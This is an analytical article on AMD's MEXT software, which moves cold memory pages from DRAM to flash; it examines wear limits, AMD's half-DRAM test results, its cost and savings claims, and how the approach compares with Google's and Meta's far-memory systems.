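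Writes reduce the rate much further. If 64 threads behaved like the program in the example, they would need about 600,000 pages per second from flash. The drive can read that many, but when DRAM is full, every page that comes in pushes another out. The 3.84 TB model can do 300,000 random writes per second, or 480,000 mixed operations if 30% are writes. A single drive could not keep up if most of the pages pushed out had changed and had to be written back. MEXT could help by writing cold pages together in long runs, which the drive handles about five times as fast, but AMD has not said whether MEXT does this.

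### Wear

Flash cells wear out as the drive rewrites them. Micron rates the 3.84 TB model for 7,000 TB of random 4-kilobyte writes during its five-year warranty, or about one full write of the drive per day. Spread evenly, that is 44 MB, or roughly 10,800 pages, per second. At that rate, a server could replace 1 TB of pages on the drive about every seven hours.

This limit can be stricter than the one on speed. A single thread in the example pushes out about 9,500 pages per second, so it could use nearly the whole allowance. The server whose programs returned to each cold page once an hour kept almost 95% of its speed, but it could write 305 MB per second. At that rate, the drive would reach 7,000 TB of writes in about nine months. Predicting more of the needed pages would not reduce the writes, because a needed page causes the same traffic whether it arrives early or late, and wrong predictions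 would add more.

Those figures assume that programs change every page before it goes back to flash. If a page has not changed and the old copy is still on the drive, the software can discard the copy in DRAM. A program that mostly reads its data could cause far less wear if MEXT keeps the old copies, but AMD has not confirmed that it does.

A drive can keep working after it passes its rating, but Lenovo Press explains that it eventually becomes read-only. MEXT could then no longer move cold pages onto it. Lenovo's warranty does not cover drives that have reached their rated limit, and the guide advises using this model only where no more than about 30% of operations are writes.

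Customers can buy drives with more endurance. Micron (2025) offers a version of the 7600 that can take three full writes per day, and Micron's XTR, a drive for heavy caching work, can take 35. A larger drive also helps, because the 15.36 TB model can absorb four times as much data as the 3.84 TB one, but it costs more. Smerdon's September 2025 slides put the price of flash per terabyte at one fiftieth to one twentieth that of DRAM. At those prices, the smaller drive costs about 8% to 19% as much as the terabyte of DRAM it replaces, and the larger one about 31% to 77%.

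## AMD's tests with half the DRAM

According to the calculations so far, a program could lose no noticeable speed or slow nearly to a standstill, depending on how it uses its pages. AMD and MEXT have reported results for a handful of real programs, most of which ran at close to 95% of their full-DRAM speed.

### Results with less DRAM

Martin reports two tests with half the DRAM, in which AMD's EDA workload kept 95% of its performance and the AI agent kept 90%. A job that takes 10 hours with full DRAM would take about 32 minutes longer at 95% and about 67 minutes longer at 90%.

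MEXT had run its own half-DRAM tests before AMD bought it. At a conference in August 2025, MEXT (2025) presented results for Redis and Memcached, which keep data in memory so that websites and other programs can look it up quickly, and for Neo4j, a database that stores records together with the links between them. All three kept 94% to 96% of their speed on an all-DRAM system. MEXT ran the tests on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and on an AMD system.

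EconoTimes reports a broader claim from AMD that certain workloads kept 95% to 99% of their performance on systems with DRAM cut by more than half.

| Workload | DRAM left | Performance kept | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design (EDA) | Half | 95% | Martin |
| AI agent | Half | 90% | Martin |
| Redis, Memcached and Neo4j | Half | 94–96% | MEXT |
| "Certain workloads" | Less than half | 95–99% | EconoTimes |

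The agent's 90% is below the range of 95% to 99%, so that range describes AMD's better results, not all of them. The 99% is also hard to interpret because repeated runs of the same program on the same server often differ by 1% or more. MEXT needs two cores, and on any processor with fewer than 200, losing two would slow a program that uses every core by more than 1%. The program that kept 99% of its speed probably had cores to spare or ran on a very large processor.

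AMD says that MEXT can reduce the DRAM an application needs by 20% to 75%, or more in some cases. This roughly matches Smerdon's claim that 1 TB can look like anything from 1.2 TB to 4 TB, since a 75% cut leaves 1 TB in place of every 4 TB. The launch claim was a two- to fourfold expansion, which corresponds to a cut of 50% to 75%. Fierce Network's *AMD tackles memory bottleneck with MEXT acquisition* also reports that claim. AMD now allows for programs whose DRAM can be cut by only a fifth.

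Good performance with 50% less DRAM does not mean that a server would perform well with 75% less. Programs that regularly use 700 GB of pages can keep them all in 1 TB of DRAM, but with 0.5 TB, about 200 GB of those pages would have to be on flash, and performance could fall sharply.

### What the Redis result depends on

A benchmark's settings can affect its results as much as the software being tested. Redis runs its commands on one main thread, so a page miss delays every request behind it. If a Redis server handles 100,000 requests per second with full DRAM, it can have about 1,000 misses per second, or one for every 95 requests, and keep 95% of its speed.

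MEXT tested the lookup programs with the memtier benchmark, which by default picks each record with equal probability. If the records filled the server's memory and half were on flash, about half the requests would have to wait for flash. Prediction could not shorten these waits because the choices are random, and the server would handle only about 29,000 requests per second.

MEXT's test must therefore have been easier than this one. MEXT may have set memtier to concentrate its requests on some of the records, which is closer to how people use a website, or the records may have taken up little more than half of the memory. The slides do not give the settings, so a company that runs Redis can't tell whether its own pattern of requests resembles the one MEXT tested.

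The Neo4j result is more surprising, because a graph database follows links from record to record and its memory use can look irregular. MEXT tested it with WDBench, a set of queries on Wikidata, the free database of facts that Wikipedia draws on. The engine may have learned which records the queries tend to visit together. Or the queries may have visited only a small part of the data, in which case most of the pages on flash would have stayed cold.

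### What a full-DRAM baseline leaves open

Even without MEXT, a server can run nearly as fast with half its DRAM if it started with more than its programs needed. For example, a program that uses 900 GB on a 2 TB server still fits in memory after half the DRAM is removed.

AMD warns customers against buying too much memory. Its paper *Make the Right Memory Choices for Your Server* reports that extra memory brings little or no benefit to some compute-intensive workloads once each core has a minimum amount. AMD's *More Isn’t Always Better* (2026) calls overprovisioning "a costly liability" at current prices. Customers who follow this advice may be able to remove some DRAM without new software.

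Further runs on the half-DRAM server would show what MEXT contributes. The tester could run the program without flash, with Linux's own swap and zswap on the same NVMe drive, and then with MEXT. If the program reaches 94% of its full-DRAM performance with swap and 95% with MEXT, the AI engine adds little and the customer may not need to pay for a licence. If it reaches only 50% with swap, the same 95% would be strong evidence that MEXT's prediction helps. AMD's comparison with full DRAM can't distinguish these cases, because it would show 95% in both.

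The results also depend on how the tester removes the DRAM. EPYC Venice processors have 16 memory channels, which are separate paths between the processor and its DRAM (AMD, 2026). A 2 TB server could have one 128 GB module on each channel. Replacing these with 64 GB modules halves the capacity and leaves all 16 channels in use. Taking out every second module halves both the capacity and the bandwidth, so a program may slow down even if it never has a page miss. A tester can also leave every module in place and tell Linux to ignore half of the memory. Customers who plan to pull modules out of existing servers should check that the test they rely on was run that way.

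AMD also chose the programs, and an average over all of AMD's customers could be much lower. John Carter, HPE's vice president of compute, told Martin that HPE had done its own basic testing of the software to learn "what works, what doesn't work" and that customers would need to pick the right workloads. Carter's suggestion that some workloads are unsuitable is more credible because HPE has a commercial interest in MEXT's success. His remarks include no performance figures.

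### Adding flash to a server's existing DRAM

TECH+ also reports results for the other way of using MEXT, in which the server keeps its DRAM and gains flash. Usable memory grows by up to three times, and EDA throughput by up to 1.4 times. Throughput, the amount of work a server finishes in a given time, can rise even when each job runs more slowly, because more jobs run at once.

Chip designers run large numbers of independent simulations, and a server can run out of memory for them while many of its cores are idle. Suppose a server has 256 cores and 2 TB of DRAM, and each simulation needs one core and 16 GB. The memory holds 128 simulations, so half of the cores are idle. If MEXT raises usable memory to 3 TB, 192 simulations fit. If each runs at 95% of its normal speed, the server does the work of about 182 full-speed simulations, or about 1.4 times its old throughput.

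In this example, a 50% increase in usable memory is enough to produce AMD's figure. The number of cores would limit the benefit of tripling the memory to 6 TB, because MEXT uses two and leaves only 254 for simulations. If all 254 were in use and throughput were still only 1.4 times the original, each simulation would run at about 71% of its normal speed.

The 1.4-fold gain also depends on the server having too little memory for its cores. If each simulation needed 8 GB, all 256 would fit in the original 2 TB, and MEXT would only take two cores away from them. For a server that is short of memory, MEXT is worth paying for if the drives and the licence add less than 40% to the cost of running the server and a DRAM upgrade wouldn't give the same improvement for less.

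Chip designers also have to consider the cost of EDA software, which can be more than the cost of the server it runs on. Companies often pay according to how many jobs they run at once, so running 192 simulations instead of 128 may require 64 more EDA licences. Even removing DRAM without running more jobs adds some licence cost, because jobs at 95% speed use each licence for about 5% longer.

### Performance per dollar

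AMD estimates that systems with a mix of DRAM and MEXT deliver 1.9 to 3.5 times the performance per dollar. EconoTimes reports the estimate without the prices behind it, but arithmetic narrows down which costs AMD could have counted.

Let s be DRAM's share of the cost of a full-DRAM server, and let r be the share of that DRAM which flash replaces. If flash costs one fiftieth as much as DRAM, the new server costs 1 − 0.98 × s × r times as much as the old one. Dividing a program's relative performance by this cost gives its performance per dollar. For a program that keeps 95% of its speed, the results are:

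| Costs counted | Half the DRAM replaced | Three quarters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Whole server, DRAM 50% of the cost | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Whole server, DRAM 74% of the cost | 1.49 | 2.08 |
| Memory only | 1.86 | 3.58 |

In the first row, DRAM is half the cost of a server, as in MEXT's 2025 slides. The second row shows DRAM's share if its price rises 2.9-fold, as TrendForce's forecasts imply, and the cost of the rest of the server stays the same.

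AMD's range of 1.9 to 3.5 is close to the bottom row. AMD may therefore have compared performance with the cost of memory alone, for cuts of between half and three quarters of the DRAM. If a server loses half its DRAM and 5% of its speed, its full price would have to fall by half to reach 1.9. Halving the DRAM cannot save that much, because DRAM is only part of the server's price. AMD could also have reached its figures by including programs that ran much faster once they had more usable memory.

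The upper rows are more useful for someone buying whole servers. Performance per dollar of 1.26 means the same work costs 21% less, and 1.49 means 33% less. An agent that keeps 90% of its speed with half the DRAM would reach 1.19 and 1.41.

All of these figures exclude the cost of the MEXT licence and assume that flash costs only 2% as much as the same amount of DRAM. AMD estimates that the added memory in its own servers costs about 18% as much. At 18%, the two results in the bottom row fall to 1.6 and 2.5, well below AMD's range.

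MEXT had claimed a smaller gain in 2025, of 1.7 times for each of Redis, Memcached and Neo4j. Even that is hard to reconcile with its own slides, in which flash costs 95% less per bit than DRAM. With DRAM at half the cost of the server, a half-DRAM system running at 95% speed delivers only 1.25 times the performance per dollar. Cloud prices may account for the difference. A cloud machine with half the memory usually has half the processor cores too and costs about half as much. A Redis server that does not need the extra cores could move to the smaller machine and save nearly half its rent, but a program that keeps all its cores busy could not.

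### Which programs are likely to suit MEXT

AMD's product page recommends the software for chip design, media and entertainment, agentic AI, and databases and analytics. The case is clearest for chip design, which has both a test result with half the DRAM and a throughput result. Chip design jobs also run long enough to give the AI engine time to learn.

In media, AMD has in mind rendering images for film and animation. A scene can contain far more detail than any one frame shows, so a renderer may load shapes and surface textures that it seldom uses. The memory pages holding them could move to flash with little slowdown. But renderers also trace rays of light as they bounce around a scene, and a ray can hit almost any object in it, so a studio would need to test its own scenes.

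"Databases and analytics" covers long table scans, which the drive's bandwidth can limit, and lookups of individual records, which can perform well if most requests go to the same few records. All three of MEXT's tests used programs that look up stored data, so they provide little evidence about long scans.

### AI models and AI agents

LeMagIT's report that MEXT will not work for AI applications conflicts with AMD's listing of agentic AI and with its statement, when it bought the start-up, that the technology could help customers "scale general-purpose and AI workloads". Both accounts can be right, because AI models and AI agents use memory in different places.

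MEXT cannot extend the memory on a GPU or other AI accelerator. AMD's MI455X accelerator, for example, has 432 GB of HBM4 memory, according to a July presentation by AMD (2026).

Flash would be too slow to hold most of a language model in any case. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a standard model reads all its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so none of them become cold. Webinar slides from the storage industry association SNIA (2025) give the example of a model with about 16 GB of weights on Nvidia's H100, a GPU with 80 GB of memory. The H100 can read these weights from its own memory in about 5 milliseconds, while reading them from Micron's 7600 flash drive would take 1.3 seconds. The model reads its weights in the same order each time, so software could easily predict which ones it needs next, but the drive still could not deliver them fast enough.

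Running the model on the server's own processor does not solve this, because with half the weights on flash, each token would require reading 8 GB from the drive, which takes about 0.7 seconds. MEXT nevertheless listed large language models among its example workloads in 2025. AMD's product page now lists agentic AI instead, which suits the software better.

A model's KV cache, the working data it keeps for each conversation, is more promising. In SNIA's example, the weights and other fixed needs take up about 21 GB of the H100. The remaining 59 GB holds the KV caches of up to about 16 users, or roughly 3.7 GB each. When a user stops typing for ten minutes, their 3.7 GB sits idle. Some software can copy idle caches from the GPU to the server's DRAM, and MEXT might then move them to flash. But programs often lock the pages they use to exchange data with a GPU, and Linux does not swap out locked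 pages.

MEXT has more opportunity to save DRAM in the ordinary programs that AI agents use. According to AMD's white paper, a single request to an agent can trigger several database queries, searches and code executions, with much of this work running on the server's processor. While an agent waits several seconds for a model to answer, some of its other programs may be idle, and their pages can become cold.

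The model's answer determines what the agent does next. The agent may open a web page, run a calculation or search a database, and each needs different memory pages. The AI engine monitors only memory use, so it may not be able to identify which pages to fetch until the agent has started its next step. This could explain why the agent in AMD's test lost 10% of its performance while the EDA workload lost only 5%.

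The meaning of the 90% figure also depends on what AMD timed. Suppose a task takes 60 seconds with full DRAM, and for 40 of those seconds the agent is waiting for a model on a GPU. Removing DRAM from the server slows only the ordinary programs that run in the other 20 seconds. If the whole task runs at 90% of its former speed, it takes 6.7 seconds longer, so those programs run at 75% of their former speed. If AMD timed only those programs, they ran at 90% of their former speed. A company that runs its agents' models on other machines would need to know which AMD measured.

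Agents often search vector databases, which find documents similar in meaning to a question. MEXT listed these as a suitable workload too, but even rare waits for flash can slow them. Many of them search by following links from one stored item to the next, so their waits for flash cannot overlap. If a search normally takes 1 millisecond and visits 1,000 items, a single 50-microsecond wait for flash reduces its speed to 95%.

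## Reports from AMD's own servers and early customers

AMD's IT department is the largest reported user of MEXT, with the software on as many as 145 servers. AMD employees depend on these servers for their work, so data from the servers could provide evidence that tests on selected programs cannot. AMD has released figures on how much memory the servers gained and what it cost, but not on how fast the servers run.

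### How much DRAM AMD's servers have

AMD describes the deployment in one line of a list of customer stories alongside its *Concurrent EDA Case Study*. AMD says that AMD IT used MEXT to add "20% more usable server memory" for 18% of the cost of the same amount of DRAM. The list alongside AMD's *CMTG Case Study* dates the story to 30 October 2026, five days before the press event in Las Vegas.

A server with 1 TB of DRAM that gains 20% has 1.2 TB of usable memory, and DRAM supplies 83% of it. This does not match Roach's report that AMD's servers run at 50% DRAM capacity. If flash had replaced half of a server's DRAM, it would add 100% to the DRAM that remained:

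| | 20% more usable memory | Half the DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Flash for each 1 TB of DRAM | 0.2 TB | 1 TB |
| DRAM's share of usable memory | 83% | 50% |
| Saving on the server's total memory cost, if flash costs 18% as much | 14% | 41% |

A mixture of the two arrangements does not explain the difference. Suppose all 145 servers would normally have the same amount of DRAM, and AMD halved it in some and left the rest alone. Flash would then add 20% overall if AMD had halved the DRAM in about 48 servers, but Roach reports more than 100.

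The two accounts would agree if AMD measured the 20% across a larger group of servers. EconoTimes reports 58 TB of added memory, or 400 GB for each of 145 servers. If each server also had 400 GB of DRAM, it would be running on half the DRAM, and its 800 GB total would be close to 768 GB, a common server size. But the larger group would then need another 232 TB of DRAM in servers without MEXT, and AMD's statement does not mention any such servers.

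AMD more probably kept its servers' existing DRAM and used flash to add about 20% more memory. The 20% comes from AMD's own description of the deployment, while the 50% and 95% in Roach's summary match the results of AMD's chip-design test. But the conflict is still unresolved, as is the claim that more than 100 working servers run with half the DRAM.

If so, AMD's IT department expanded usable memory only 1.2 times, well short of the two to four times that MEXT promised at its launch. A small expansion is much easier for the software than a half-DRAM server. If a server has 2 TB of DRAM and 0.4 TB of flash, at most about 107 million pages are on the drive. With 64 busy threads, the server can keep 95% of its speed without any prediction if programs need each of those pages no more than once every 28 minutes on average. If half of a 2 TB total is on flash, the drive holds 268 million pages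 and the limit falls to once every 70 minutes. With the smaller expansion, MEXT also needs to find only the coldest sixth of the pages, instead of the coldest half.

How well MEXT works also depends on the type of work a server does. EconoTimes calls AMD's machines "hosts", a word IT departments often use for servers that run virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical server). Administrators tend to give each virtual machine enough memory for its busiest hour, so much of that memory is idle the rest of the time. If AMD's hosts run virtual machines, they probably suit MEXT well, but their success would be weak evidence that MEXT also suits chip design or databases.

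The added memory may also be partly empty, since usable memory measures only capacity. A server whose programs never fill its DRAM would run equally well without another 400 GB. AMD could settle this by publishing how much of the 58 TB its programs occupy and the same servers' response times before and after it installed MEXT.

### Two sets of savings

AMD has given two estimates of its savings. EconoTimes reports that the first deployment "spanned 86 to 145 hosts" and cost about $601,000, while AMD estimated that the same expansion with DRAM would have cost $3.3 million. The deployment therefore cost about 18% as much as the DRAM expansion would have, a saving of about $2.7 million, or 82%, so these figures and AMD's one-line summary probably come from the same calculation.

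Smerdon's figures are higher. Martin reports that AMD has avoided an estimated $4.9 million in DRAM costs on 145 servers, and quotes Smerdon's figure of an 83% saving per system.

A growing deployment could explain the difference. If AMD started with 86 servers and later reached 145, the smaller sum might cover the first 86 and the larger one all of them. In that case, the amounts per server should be similar. The comparison is complicated by the phrase "avoided DRAM costs", which could mean either the full price of the DRAM that AMD did not buy or what remained after it paid for MEXT and the drives:

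| Reading | DRAM cost per server | Net saving per server | Net saving on 2,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.3 million of DRAM for 86 servers | $38,400 | $31,400 | $63 million |
| $3.3 million of DRAM for 145 servers | $22,800 | $18,600 | $37 million |
| $4.9 million net saving on 145 servers | $40,700 | $33,800 | $68 million |
| $4.9 million of DRAM for 145 servers | $33,800 | $28,000 | $56 million |

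The first row is close to the third and fairly close to the fourth, while the second is far below both. The first row also agrees with AMD's target of saving more than $60 million by the end of 2027. These comparisons suggest that the $3.3 million covers 86 servers.

The memory figures fit 145 servers better than 86. If 58 TB is 20% of the original memory, the servers started with 290 TB. That is exactly 2 TB each for 145 servers, a standard size, but about 3.4 TB each for 86, which is not a standard size but could be the average of a mix of 2 TB and 4 TB servers. The match with 145 may be a coincidence, because AMD rounded both the 58 TB and the 20%.

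A change in DRAM prices is unlikely to explain the gap. If both estimates covered the same 58 TB, the second would have to assume a DRAM price at least 48% higher. EconoTimes and Martin published their reports only five days apart, and TrendForce had forecast a rise of 13–18% for the whole third quarter. The growing deployment is a better explanation, but AMD would need to say how many servers each estimate covered to confirm it.

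### Why the added memory cost $10 per gigabyte

AMD estimated that 58 TB of DRAM would cost $3.3 million, or about $57 per gigabyte. The memory it added with MEXT cost about $10 per gigabyte, so DRAM was 5.5 times as expensive. MEXT, however, says DRAM costs 50 times as much as flash. At one fiftieth of AMD's DRAM price, 58 TB of flash would cost $66,000, about a ninth of what AMD spent.

The $601,000 figure comes without a breakdown. One possible explanation is that AMD bought far more flash than it used as memory, because each server needs its own drive for MEXT, however little of it the software fills. At one fiftieth of AMD's DRAM price, a 3.84 TB drive costs about $4,400. Fitting one in each of 145 servers would cost about $634,000, within 6% of the reported sum, and each server would use only about a tenth of its drive for the added 400 GB. For 86 servers, the drives would cost about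 $376,000, leaving $225,000 for other expenses.

If drives make up most of the cost, larger expansions would be cheaper per gigabyte. The same drive could add 2 TB instead of 400 GB, which would reduce the cost from about $10 to $2 per gigabyte. The 18% in AMD's summary would then be too pessimistic for a customer replacing half of a large server's DRAM.

The $601,000 may include staff time for installing drives and testing programs, but perhaps not a licence, because AMD owns the software and can use it for free. A full account would also include the two processor cores that MEXT needs on each server. Across 145 servers, that is 290 cores, more than a 256-core processor has.

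The saving also depends on AMD's assumed DRAM price of $57 per gigabyte. If DRAM cost half as much, spending the same $601,000 would save 64% instead of 82%, and at about $10 per gigabyte it would save nothing. A cloud company with a multi-year supply contract may pay much less than AMD assumed, so it would need to repeat the calculation with its own price to estimate its saving.

AMD's DRAM price may be high partly because increasing a server's memory by a fifth is awkward. Servers work best with identical modules on every memory channel. A server with sixteen 128 GB modules and no free slots cannot take another 400 GB unless its owner replaces modules with larger ones. The owner then pays for much more than 400 GB of new DRAM, but can sell the old modules or use them elsewhere. An estimate that counts the new modules but not the value of the old ones would make MEXT look better than it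 is.

Smerdon's 83% "per system" saving applies only to the cost of the added memory, not of the whole server. A company that buys a new server with 20% extra memory still pays full price for the original DRAM, so using flash for the extra part cuts its total memory cost by about 14%. If DRAM is half the cost of the server before the expansion, the whole machine costs about 7% less than it would with DRAM alone. If DRAM is 74% of the cost, as recent price rises may have made it, the saving is about 11%.

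### Avoided purchases and money saved

An avoided cost, the price of something a company decides not to buy, counts as savings only if the company would otherwise have bought it. EconoTimes makes this distinction, describing AMD's 82% figure as a projected comparison rather than savings already recorded.

MEXT saved AMD $2.7 million if AMD would otherwise have bought all 58 TB of DRAM. If high prices would have led AMD to buy only half as much, it would have spent $1.65 million, so the saving was about $1.05 million. If it would have bought no DRAM, AMD spent an extra $601,000 but gained capacity. AMD broke even if it would otherwise have bought 10.6 TB of DRAM, and saved money if it would have bought more.

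High DRAM prices therefore help AMD's case less than they appear to, because a higher price increases the estimated avoided cost but makes it less likely that AMD would have paid it. At $57 per gigabyte, an IT department has good reason to look for other solutions first, such as moving programs from crowded servers to ones with spare memory. Linux's free compression tool, zswap, might also have provided some of the capacity. The fairest estimate would compare MEXT with the cheapest workable alternative, which may not have been new DRAM.

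A budget or order that AMD reduced after installing MEXT would show that it had avoided real purchases. Records of servers that had been running out of memory would also help, by showing that the IT department needed the capacity. Without either, $2.7 million and $4.9 million are estimates of what the added memory would be worth at AMD's DRAM price.

### The plan for 2,000 servers

To reach 2,000 servers in 2027, AMD would have to add 1,855 to the 145 in its initial deployment. If it spreads the work over the year, it would convert about 155 a month, more than in the whole initial deployment.

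At the rate Smerdon gives, $4.9 million saved on 145 servers, 2,000 servers would save about $68 million. AMD's target is a little lower. EconoTimes reports it as more than $60 million in total by the end of 2027, which works out to more than $30,000 per server. The target is consistent with the savings AMD already claims, but it is not separate evidence for them, since AMD may have calculated it in the same way.

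At $57 per gigabyte for DRAM and $10 for MEXT, AMD saves about $47 for each gigabyte it adds with MEXT instead of DRAM. To meet its target of saving $30,000 per server, it would need to add about 645 GB to each one. That would expand the memory of a server with 2 TB of DRAM by about a third, more than the 20% AMD has reported so far. On the same assumptions, replacing 1 TB of DRAM in each of 2,000 servers would save about $93 million, so AMD either expects to replace less than 1 TB per server or has set a cautious target.

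Falling DRAM prices would reduce the $60 million saving. If DRAM became 30% cheaper before AMD converted most of the servers, and the cost of MEXT stayed the same, the saving on 645 GB would fall from $30,000 to about $19,000 per server, or $38 million for all 2,000.

AMD's plan to put the software on 2,000 of its own servers suggests that it has caused no serious trouble on the first 145. But AMD also has a product to sell, and a large deployment of its own is good advertising. It can also still reduce or delay the planned expansion.

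The first deployment is also too small and recent to show how well servers cope when a MEXT drive fails. AMD bought the start-up in mid-June and published its summary at the end of October. If AMD installed the software after the purchase, no server had run it for more than four and a half months by then. If each server has one drive and one drive in 200 fails each year, the expected number of failures in that time is about 0.3, so AMD may not have had any. A deployment of 2,000 servers would have about ten a year.

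If a drive fails, a program that needs a page stored only on that drive will probably crash. If the server runs virtual machines, one failure could affect several of them. Keeping a second copy on another drive would prevent this but require more flash and more writing. AMD has not explained how MEXT handles a failed drive.

### Users outside AMD

The few outside users of the software on record include customers of International Computer Concepts, a company in Northbrook, Illinois, that builds and sells servers with AMD processors. Its chief technology officer, Alexey Stolyar, told Martin that a few of its customers are using the software now, and that the company was MEXT's primary hardware partner before AMD bought the start-up. Stolyar called the software one of the company's "more innovative ways" to help customers besides having them buy more memory.

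Stolyar's account is useful but very limited evidence that MEXT works well enough for some organisations outside AMD to keep it. He did not name the customers or say how many servers they use, what programs they run, or how speed or cost changed. His company also sells the systems, so reports from the customers themselves would be better evidence.

Stolyar said AMD's purchase of MEXT "disrupted the flow" of his company's work with MEXT, and that his company was discussing with AMD how to resume it. The restriction to EPYC may also affect existing customers. Anyone who installed MEXT on an Intel server would need to ask whether AMD will keep providing updates and support.

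NAND Research reports that AMD and MEXT had early customer deployments in media and entertainment, chip design and gaming before the purchase. AMD now recommends the software for the first two uses but does not list gaming, although online games can keep large amounts of data in memory for players who are in another part of the game or not playing. NAND Research does not name the customers, but AMD could be one of the chip-design users, since it designs chips and worked closely with the start-up.

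MEXT's published performance figures come from benchmarks, not from customers' working servers. AMD's list of customer stories from the autumn of 2026 includes Booking.com, LinkedIn and Naver Cloud, but those stories are about AMD's processors. The MEXT story in the list is about AMD's own IT department.

HPE may become a better source. John Carter of HPE told Martin that the company was qualifying MEXT for its main Gen13 servers with EPYC Venice processors, but he gave no figures from its early tests. Qualification tests whether hardware and software work together reliably enough for a manufacturer to sell and support the combination. Carter also said that AMD had concentrated on "a few key lead workloads", which suggests that HPE will recommend MEXT only for particular uses.

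Carter calls HPE a lead partner in bringing MEXT to market, so HPE has reason to favour the software. But HPE would also have to handle complaints from customers whose programs slowed down. A list from HPE of workloads that failed its tests would be especially valuable.

### How AMD plans to sell it

By November 2026, AMD had not announced a price for the MEXT licence or a date for general sale. It declined to make Smerdon available for Martin's follow-up questions. The product page directs buyers to AMD's sales staff.

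AMD intends to sell MEXT through server manufacturers and channel partners (companies that resell and install other firms' products). Under its arrangement with AMD, HPE will first promote its "Mext-ready" servers, which have either dedicated NVMe drives or empty bays for them. Later, HPE will be able to include a MEXT licence with the server. A company could therefore buy a suitable server before the software is available and decide about the licence afterwards.

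Carter said HPE was still working out how its channel partners would sell the servers and software. He expected the company might have more to share at its HPE Discover event in Barcelona in December 2026.

AMD has not announced a price, but customers can calculate the most that a licence could be worth to them. On AMD's figures, MEXT saves $18,600 per server before any licence fee if the $3.3 million covers 145 servers, or $31,400 if it covers 86. A single payment of $5,000 per server would reduce the saving from 82% to 60% with 145 servers, or to 69% with 86. An annual fee of $5,000 per server would total $25,000 over five years, which is more than the whole saving with 145 servers and most of it with 86.

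## What other companies and researchers have measured

Google and Meta have moved cold pages out of DRAM on far more servers than AMD has, and neither was selling the software. They measured how much memory data-centre programs leave idle and how much of it can be moved before those programs slow down.

### Google's compressed pages

In 2016, Google began compressing cold pages and keeping them in DRAM, where each typically takes up about a third of its original space. In *Software-Defined Far Memory in Warehouse-Scale Computers*, Lagar-Cavilla, Ahn and colleagues (2019) found that an average of 32% of the memory in use was cold, meaning that no program had used it for at least two minutes. Google gives a lower figure of about 20% in *Persistent Memory as Memory*, from the Linux Plumbers Conference, perhaps because that figure covers all the memory in its servers, including memory that no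 program has claimed.

Programs accessed 15% of their cold memory every minute, which allows a rough test of AMD's claim. If the 2 TB server with 64 busy threads matched Google's averages and kept all its cold pages on flash, about 172 million pages would be on the drive, and each thread would access about 6,700 of them per second. Without prediction, the server would run at about 75% of full-DRAM speed. For the server to reach 95%, prediction would have to prevent 84% of the waits for flash.

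That would free only a third of the DRAM. To free half, the software would also have to move pages that programs had used within the last two minutes. The result depends on the memory per thread, which is 32 GB in this example. With 8 GB per thread, preventing 37% of the waits would be enough.

Google moved much less than this. It limited the pages that could return from compressed memory each minute to 0.2% of a program's working set, which is the set of pages the program had used within two minutes. For each program, the software recorded how long pages had been idle when the program used them again. Every minute, it calculated the shortest idle time that would have kept returns under the limit, and it used the results from past minutes to decide which pages to compress next. If the latest minute required a longer idle time, the software switched to it at once.

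Under this rule, Google compressed about 20% of its cold memory, or 6% of all memory in use, and cut its DRAM costs by 4–5%. It found no statistically meaningful change in its programs' performance. For the database Bigtable, Google compared randomly chosen machines with and without compression, and the difference in processor efficiency was within the range of random variation.

AMD's tests allow a much larger loss of speed than Google's limit does. Under Google's limit, a server with a 1 TB working set could bring back about 8,900 pages per second, or 140 for each of 64 threads. A server that keeps 95% of its speed can have about 1,000 misses per second on each thread. Each flash read takes about eight times as long as the 6 microseconds Google needed to decompress a page.

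Google had good reason to be strict about slowdowns. Lagar-Cavilla and colleagues warn that even a few percent could cancel out the savings. Saving 4–5% of DRAM costs does not justify losing 5% of computing power, but halving DRAM might, if DRAM is half the cost of a server.

The share of cold memory also varied widely, from 1% to 52% between machines in the same cluster. Among jobs, it was at least 43% for the top tenth and below 9% for the bottom tenth. Google concluded that some machines would have too little DRAM if slower memory made up half of every machine's capacity. AMD can avoid this problem by choosing which servers to convert, but good results on those servers would then be weak evidence about the rest.

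### Meta's use of flash

Meta's system is closer to MEXT because it can move pages to NVMe drives as well as compress them. *TMO* (Weiner, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) reported that the system saved 20–32% of total memory across millions of servers. About 13 percentage points came from supporting software, such as logging tools, which tolerates delays better than the main applications. The applications contributed the other 7–19 points.

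Meta limits slowdowns by measuring how long programs wait. Linux records the share of time in which at least one of a program's processes is waiting for memory, and Meta tries to keep this share below 0.1%. Every six seconds, its software decides how much memory to move out:

memory to move = memory in use × 0.0005 × (1 − share of time waiting / 0.1%)

A program that uses 100 GB gives up 50 MB if it never waits, 25 MB if it waits 0.05% of the time, and nothing if it waits 0.1% or more. The 0.1% limit allows only about 20 separate 50-microsecond flash reads per second across the whole program.

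Weiner and colleagues argue that this works better than Google's limit on returning pages. When they ran the same web application on a server with a fast drive and on one with a slow drive, the server with the fast drive brought back more pages per second and also handled more requests, so a fixed limit on returns would have held back the better server.

In seven large applications at Meta, an average of about 35% of memory had been idle for at least five minutes, ranging from 19% to 62%. Web, one of Meta's largest applications, had the highest share, but moving its pages to flash saved only about 4% of its memory because Web is sensitive to delays. Compressing those pages instead saved 13%. For other applications, whose data did not compress well, flash saved 10–19% with no noticeable slowdown.

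Meta's drives may partly explain the poor result for Web. Depending on the drive model, the slowest 1% of operations took from about 0.5 to more than 9 milliseconds. A faster drive might allow larger savings, and so might software that fetches pages before Web needs them.

Meta's tests also support the other use of MEXT, adding flash to a server that is short of memory. Web servers that ran short of memory lost more than 20% of their request rate over about two hours. The request rate no longer declined when Meta's software moved cold pages out of DRAM.

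Meta limits these writes to 1 MB per second, or about 250 pages per second, to protect its drives from wear. Micron's 3.84 TB drive is rated to endure 44 MB of writes per second, but Meta's drives were older and also stored ordinary files. The half-DRAM server whose programs returned to each cold page once an hour could write 305 MB per second. Meta can stay within its limit only by moving much colder pages than that server does, or far fewer of them.

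| | DRAM saved | Scale | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, compression | 4–5% of DRAM cost | Google's data centres | No meaningful change found |
| Meta, compression and flash | 20–32% of total memory | Millions of servers | Waiting kept to about 0.1% of the time |
| Meta, flash only | 10–19% for some applications, 4% for Web | Individual applications | None noticeable |
| AMD's IT servers | 17% of usable memory is flash | Up to 145 servers | Not published |
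| AMD's half-DRAM tests | 50% | Selected programs | 5–10% |

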